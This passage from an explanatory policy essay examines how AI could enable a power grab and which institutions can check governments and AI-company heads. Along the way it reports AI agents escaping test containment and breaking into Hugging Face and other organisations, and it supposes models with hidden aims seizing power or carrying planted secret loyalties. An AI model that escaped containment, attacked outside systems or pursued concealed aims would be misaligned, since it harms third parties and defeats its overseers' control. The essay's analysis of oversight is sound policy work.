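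The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also still mostly a forecast. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and they note that this share has been remarkably stable for more than a century. If their forecast is right, the share should eventually start to fall steeply, which would give some warning.

### Objections to the forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that AI will transform society suddenly. In an April 2025 essay, they argued that AI is a "normal technology", meaning a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car or the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). As a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell describes their three stages, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law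 firms to use it is diffusion. Diffusion tends to be slow because organisations have to change how they work. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and useful products, so a model's test scores are a poor guide to its effects.

If armies and ministries take many years to hand over their work to AI, legislators will have time to notice and forbid systems that are loyal to one person. Slow adoption gives less protection against someone with exclusive access to a powerful system. A chief executive who wants to use his company's best system for a plot doesn't have to wait for law firms or hospitals to adopt it. Security agencies may also move faster than other organisations. Chinese police signed contracts for the technology within months of local unrest, though signing a contract is easier than using the technology well.

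AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that the effects may come gradually at first, but argues that even a slow transformation can be unlike any earlier one. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could apply to such a transformation, because it depends on AI replacing people and hardly at all on how quickly that happens. The companion essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that "normal" was not meant to understate how hard it is to adapt to AI. It recommends resilience, meaning policies that let society adapt as problems appear. Resilience works well for problems that people can correct afterwards, but they may not be able to reverse a successful coup.

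A second reason for doubt is that a plotter's rivals will have AI too. Forethought accepts that if everyone had similar capabilities, groups could keep each other in check and a small group would find it hard to seize a country. No developer has had an overwhelming lead so far, but a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI systems start to speed up their own development. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a head of government who can put pressure on all of them. And rivals, like human overseers, can help only if they find out about the plot and are willing to act.

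Physical bottlenecks are perhaps the best reason to expect a slower power grab. AI systems can design a drone quickly, but someone still has to obtain the parts, build a factory, test the product and find enough electricity. Suppose a plot needs 4 months of planning and design and 8 months of physical work. If AI makes the planning and design ten times as fast, the plot takes 8.4 months instead of 12. With the original detection rate and response time, the chance of stopping it still falls from 45 to 21 per cent.

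Forethought replies that AI could eventually automate the physical work as well. It cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but acknowledges that robots need to improve significantly before they can match people at every task. A plotter might also hack autonomous weapons the army already has instead of building anything. This would work only if the army relied heavily on such weapons and enough of them shared flaws that let an attacker seize or disable many at once.

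Finally, AI systems are unreliable, and a plotter can't rehearse a coup under real conditions. If one officer misunderstands an order, the damage may stay small, but thousands of copies of the same AI system could all make the same mistake. A system might also refuse at the critical moment or leak the plan. Developers struggle to make AI systems reliably refuse harmful requests, and plotters could find it just as hard to make them reliably obey. The most capable systems might even have aims of their own. Forethought suggests that a coup leader who relied on such systems without knowing about those aims might succeed at first and then lose power to them.

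Doubts like these should deter a cautious leader more than an overconfident one. An overconfident leader may be relying on an AI adviser that tells him what he wants to hear about the risk.

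## Who can check a government's own use of AI?

A government that automates its work needs fewer people who might object, but tribunals, ombudsmen and courts can still object from outside. In Australia, they took years to stop Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that the welfare agency, Centrelink, used from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim money from people it said it had overpaid. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI.

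Benefit recipients report their earnings every fortnight, but Robodebt took each person's yearly total from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. Averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, so the system flags her as having hidden income. She gets a bill unless she can find old payslips to disprove this. At its peak, the automated system sent out about 20,000 notices a week, which is about as many discrepancies as staff had previously reviewed in a year.

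| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the social services department | Advised that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Warned the head of her department that the debts were wrong |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal | Ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis, in an unpublished decision that bound nobody else |
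| April 2017 | Ombudsman | Criticised the scheme's fairness but did not rule on its legality |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful; the department never had the draft finalised |
| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton, a recipient | Sued in the Federal Court |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Advised that the debts were unlawful |
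| November 2019 | Government and Federal Court | The government stopped relying on averaging alone; the court declared another recipient's debt invalid |
| July 2023 | Royal commission | Reported that the scheme was neither fair nor legal |

Government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began, and Carney ruled on it about six months after the full launch. The government took another 32 months to stop the scheme, and during that time it kept individual objections from spreading. The department did not appeal against Carney's decision, though an appeal could have led to a public ruling, and the government did not reappoint him when his term ended that year. After Masterton sued, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. According to the royal commission, officials also misled the ombudsman's office about the legal advice.

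Centrelink wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025. The officials responsible faced lighter consequences. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed received penalties such as fines and demotions, but none lost their job. The anti-corruption commission initially declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. The royal commission itself depended on the 2022 election, which the opposition won after promising to set up the inquiry.

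### Who can see what a system is doing?

Unlike Robodebt's victims, who received letters, people whom police or intelligence agencies examine with AI often don't know it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial-recognition software matched a shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. He learned about the software only from what detectives let slip while questioning him. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone and to review earlier cases.

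To find out whether an agency is abusing an AI system, an overseer needs the system's instructions and logs. The instructions set out what the system should do, and the logs record what people asked it and how it responded. The table shows who can see them when a US military or intelligence agency uses AI.

| Who | What they can see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | The instructions, and whatever logs it keeps | Its leaders may be the ones abusing the system |
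| The supplier | How it trained the model, but usually not how the agency uses it | Secrecy, and contracts that forbid it to keep data |
| Inspector general | Agency records | Few technical staff, and the president can dismiss them |
| Congress | What agencies report or committees obtain | Classification and a lack of expertise |
| Courts | What the parties to a case submit | Somebody has to know enough to sue |

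The obstacle for courts is especially serious in intelligence cases. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

Inspectors general were struggling to oversee AI well before the dismissals of 2025. Michael Atkinson, a former inspector general of the intelligence community, wrote in The Information that in April 2019 he had formally raised an "urgent concern" about the lack of government funding for AI oversight. AI has since become much more important to the work he was supposed to oversee. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that US forces used Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran.

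### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed whether a company that supplies AI to the military may limit how it is used. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

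That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

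Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, which belong to the president and his appointees. The Pentagon also worried that Claude might fail when commanders needed it. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

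On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He formally designated the company on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

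Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. Lin considered the law that covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising the Pentagon's views. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced his decision. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

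The other law covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not doubt the company's intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate".

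The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

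### Can a supplier act as a check?

A supplier can limit a government's use of AI through its contract or through how it trains the model. Contractual limits are hard to enforce. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude and has no technical way to stop it from breaking the terms. Claude Gov, its model for national security work, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot block requests. Asking how the model is used also proved risky for the company. After an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, Michael cited the question as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

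A supplier can train a model to refuse some requests, which works without the supplier monitoring how the model is used. Anthropic cannot change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it, so the refusals would also remain in place during a dispute. But the Pentagon tests each model before approving it and can reject one that refuses too much. The D.C. Circuit has now accepted that built-in restrictions can make a supplier a national security risk.

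The government can also turn to a competitor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Suppliers have the same coordination problem as protesters, because a joint refusal would be much harder to punish than a single one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a court brief supporting Anthropic from some OpenAI and Google employees, who were acting in a personal capacity.

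A supplier has some leverage because replacing it takes time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and still used it in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The company still went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller one might have given in. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards.

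Hegseth's objection to a corporate veto deserves weight even if his response was unlawful. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that could switch off an army's software during a war would itself be dangerous. A supplier may help most by warning the public before an abuse happens. Because Anthropic refused, voters and legislators know that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits on either use, though they don't know whether it planned either one.

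### The rules and their gaps

A clause allowing "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the agency is usually the first to decide what is lawful. Centrelink, for example, kept claiming debts for years after government lawyers had said this was unlawful.

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the secretary can rescind it at any time. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, so legislators should at least learn of them. Forethought notes that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, though such systems might eventually command whole battalions. Surveillance law also has a gap, because agencies can buy Americans' personal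 data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI makes it far easier to combine those purchases into a profile of each person.

Civilian agencies face more rules. The White House budget office has issued instructions for buying AI, and agencies must list their uses of AI and assess those with a high impact on people. These requirements largely exempt national security systems. Another order requires the government's AI models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but a model could meet both requirements and still carry out an illegal command.

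An executive order of June 2026 directs officials to develop a voluntary framework with the companies that build the most advanced models. This seems to be the order that Forethought says will give parts of the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Early access could help officials find dangerous flaws, but it also gives the government a period of exclusive use. A framework for examining companies' models does little to restrain how officials use them.

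Congress could close some of these gaps through the annual defence bill, which legislators treat as essential and which often includes measures that would fail on their own. The rules need to be in law because the executive can revoke a directive or executive order whenever it wants.

The European Union's AI Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places. Exceptions include searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes, and police generally need prior approval from a court or independent authority. Many police systems will also have to keep logs once the act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. However, the act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. A government can therefore try to avoid the act by classing domestic surveillance as national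 security, although it would still be subject to national laws and courts.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas, and an opposition majority has more reason to do so than the president's party. The law firm Jones Walker expects them to look at national security uses of AI, the voluntary review of new models, procurement rules and agencies' assessments of high-impact AI (*AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"*, 2026).

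Some of the investigations that members of Congress have promised so far are about matters other than the government's own use of AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list, with categories for AI companies and for surveillance by the homeland security department. The latest entries are mostly about the chipmaker Nvidia, which reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November after pressure from Trump. Democrats want to know whether officials helped Nvidia evade export controls, and several Republicans are also asking questions. Committees have limited staff, and a public scandal could easily take time away from investigating classified military systems.

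Passing new laws will be difficult because Democrats have neither the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster nor the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress can hold him in contempt, but it relies on the Justice Department to prosecute.

Congress has more power over money, because the president needs Congress to pass spending bills. It could refuse to fund weapons that attack without human approval, or make funding conditional on tests and audits. If the president vetoed such a bill, he would lose the rest of the money in it. But legislators would have to risk a government shutdown, and many spending restrictions expire after a year. The defence bill can attract broader support. In January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill with many Republican votes.

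### Proposals for closing the gaps

Forethought recommends requiring agencies to log all their use of AI and treating the logs as federal records, which officials may not delete at will. Automated tools could then flag suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a court that handles classified cases. To be useful, the logs would have to record who gave each instruction, which model carried it out and what the model did. An overseer outside the executive branch would also need a copy, because an agency could alter or withhold its own.

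A bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write standards for controlling AI agents. The law firm Jones Walker expects tamper-evident logs to be part of this approach. The bill is meant to keep agents secure, but the logs could also reveal misuse by officials. Unless the outgoing Congress passes the bill, members will have to reintroduce it in January.

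Full logs of police and intelligence work would contain sensitive information about millions of people, and a leader who controlled the logs could use that information against them. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* therefore suggests limiting what officials may use the logs for and letting judges control access. Better logs also do little to speed up slow responses, such as the 32 months the government took to stop Robodebt after Carney's ruling.

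Congress also needs people who can understand the information it receives. From 1974 to 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff gave it independent advice on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) proposes rebuilding the office and notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. A new office could make it harder for witnesses to evade questions at hearings, but its staff would need security clearances to examine military AI, and the executive branch usually decides who gets them.

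Forethought also proposes expanding the Government Accountability Office's capacity to audit AI in national security agencies. More auditors would help only if agencies gave them access. Some agencies already ignore the office's requests, and the law bars it from suing for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. Giving the office a right to those records would probably help more than a larger budget, but the president could veto the change.

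Other proposals aim to keep a single person from controlling an automated army. Forethought suggests capping how much autonomous force one person may command, requiring several people to approve some actions, and programming weapons not to operate in certain places. A cap would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter needs 10,000 armed drones to hold a capital, and that each officer he approaches has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If each officer may command up to 2,000 drones, the plotter needs five officers, and the chance that all of them cooperate is 77 per cent. If the limit is 100 drones, he needs 100 officers, and the chance falls to 0.6 per cent.

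Real officers would not act independently, and a plotter would choose the most loyal ones. Dividing command could also slow an army down against a foreign enemy without such limits, though a hacker would find it harder to seize every weapon at once. Protecting the cap itself is the hardest part. If it exists only in software, anyone who can update the software can remove it, so updates would also need approval from people the commander cannot dismiss.

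## Who can check the head of an AI company?

Anthropic could resist the Pentagon because it decided what Claude would do before handing it over. A chief executive who wanted to abuse his power would benefit from the same control. He could use his company's systems before anyone outside knew they existed, with no outside supplier to object. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, that a system used inside the company may have fewer safeguards than the version customers get. They expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves as competition grows, and warn that a company could gain great power this way without outsiders noticing.

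The public learned about one such system in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model".

If a chief executive had a system like this read his directors' messages, search a regulator's network for weaknesses, or give the next model a secret loyalty to him, only a few engineers might need to know. Directors, employees, regulators and outside evaluators could each stop him in principle, if they found out in time.

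### Boards

A board can dismiss a chief executive immediately and without proving a crime. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

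The directors had depended heavily on what others told them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of the material came from the chief technology officer. The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to fight it, so the staff and investors had not heard their case when they had to choose a side.

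A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, which contained no accusation that he had abused his power. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

Employees could make the same threat to resign en masse against a chief executive who did abuse his power. But if AI systems did most of the research, the company could survive their departure more easily, and he would have less reason to fear the threat.

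OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider the company's mission and not its shareholders' returns. A safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, but that power may be little check on models the company never plans to release. At the time of the change, nearly all the directors, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so the foundation had little independence from the company it oversaw.

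Directors elsewhere may have even less freedom to act. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him. Political pressure can also reverse a board's decision. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. He had admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

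### Employees

Engineers would probably notice an abuse before the directors did, but reporting it could cost them a lot of money. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

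Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

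OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees who report problems in good faith, and the company also has an anonymous reporting line. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of violations. Those teams ultimately work for the chief executive, so employees may not trust them with a complaint about him. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, though xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs at the time.

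California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses complaints about executives. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it.

The law's protection against retaliation is narrow, however. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They can report violations of SB 53 itself, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One listed kind is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the chief executive ordered and supervised the attack, an engineer might struggle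 to show that it qualified.

She could rely on an older California law that protects employees who report lawbreaking, since hacking is a crime. But secretly training a model to favour the chief executive may not break any law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of this gap. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), it would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. A hidden loyalty in software for the army would presumably qualify. The bill would also make contracts that waive these rights unenforceable.

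Even under the bill, an employee would be protected only if she reported to her company or to government officials, not to a journalist. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not cover fears of highly speculative harms either. This could discourage an engineer who sees only one suspicious piece of a larger plan from reporting it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

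The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time. But many of the engineers who build the leading American models work outside Europe.

None of these measures lists abuse of power by an executive as something employees may report, so they protect such a report only if the abuse also breaks a relevant law or creates one of the dangers they describe. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, some extra protection if the executive is also defrauding shareholders.

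### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The table separates the legal duties of AI companies from requests and promises.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What companies are to do | Would it reveal an executive's misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery | Only if it risks mass casualties or enormous damage |
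| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Only in similar cases |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Possibly, if the model is on the EU market |
| House Democrats' request | Voluntary | Report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours | Only if the company counts it as a safety incident |
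| White House accord | Voluntary | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | Only if auditors look for it |
| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary, under contracts | Give outsiders access to chosen models, records and staff | Mostly by chance |

SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Officials could learn from these summaries that a powerful unreleased model exists. But the company writes the assessment, and a chief executive is unlikely to include the risk that he will misuse the model himself.

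Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor doesn't have to take the company's word for what it does, but she usually checks the company's conduct against a standard. If that standard is the company's own safety framework, and the framework concerns only dangerous models, she could approve a company whose chief executive was using a model that worked as intended against his rivals.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers mainly concern models that companies place on the EU market. Under the AI Act's preamble, a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the rules if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. A model used to spy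 on people would not meet that condition, but the Commission would have to find out about the spying before it could act. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that most could be read to cover internal use, though company lawyers will presumably prefer the narrower reading.

US Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report known or suspected sabotage or manipulation of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The Pentagon would have to receive reports of the most urgent cases within 72 hours, and the armed services committees seven days later. The requirement could cover a secret loyalty that an executive had planted in a military product, but the bill relies on the executive's own company to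 report it. Lau and colleagues say that Representative Lori Trahan is considering audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

Congress can start investigating AI companies without a new law. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena records from the five companies they have asked to report incidents within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review (2026).

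### How long did disclosure take in 2026?

The Hugging Face attack and the other 2026 incidents in which companies' AI agents entered outside systems give some idea of how quickly companies notice what their own systems are doing and tell others about it. None of these incidents was an executive's power grab. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported that its models were trying to solve the tests they had been given and that nobody intended the attack.

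| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents at OpenAI began communicating with one another in unexpected ways | – |
| Early July | Agents caused an outage in an internal system | – |
| 9–13 July | Agents acted on the open internet and broke into Hugging Face | 0–4 |
| 15 or 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | 6–7 |
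| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible | 11 |
| About 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | 12 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, including the earlier signs | 48 |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | 130 |

The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face's own analysis, which counted 17,600 hacking actions, according to *Politico*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) counts the delay from the weekend of 11 July.

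Most of the delay in July came before OpenAI knew what had happened, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after finding out. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore have made little difference. The SB 53 deadline might not have applied, because most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The earlier signs took longer to become public, with more than two months passing between the unexpected communication in May and the published report.

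Eleven days is much shorter than the average of ten months before discovery in the illustrative model of a power grab. Hugging Face had a strong interest in investigating the break-in and no reason to keep it quiet. If a chief executive used an internal model to plan a political campaign or find compromising material on a director, his targets might not notice anything for months. He could also order staff to delete records or stop an investigation, which nobody at OpenAI is known to have done.

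Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public, about three months for the earliest. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the Hugging Face revelations prompted a wave of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. That timing suggests some incidents stayed undiscovered or undisclosed until one company's victim had spoken publicly.

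### Prosecutors and regulators

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents" and alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, writes that the state alleges more than 80 escapes from containment. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has investigated the incidents openly. No court has yet tested these claims.

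*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though courts can count violations differently. Orders to change how the company tests its models would matter more, as would internal records obtained through the lawsuit. Lawyers looking for safety failures could also find evidence of an executive's misuse in those records. But the state took four months just to file the case, even though OpenAI's part in the attack was already public.

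The Federal Trade Commission has also begun investigating AI companies. It can demand documents and testimony, which would let it see much more than outsiders usually can. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners at will. An executive who is useful to the president may therefore have less to fear from the commission than one who has quarrelled with him. California's voters elect their attorney general, so he is more independent of the president.

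### Evaluators inside the companies

The main response to the summer's incidents was voluntary. On 12 September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes assessments by external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

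Evaluators who work inside the company could find problems much earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. They also come too late to catch a chief executive who is already using the model. Outsiders can study unreleased models if companies agree. In 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR did so with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

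Anthropic has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. India's pollution auditors had a similar conflict of interest when factories paid them. A group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

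OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Their assignments, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and in the assessors' own announcements, concern how models behave:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test whether models covertly work against their developers, including during internal deployment (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
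- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
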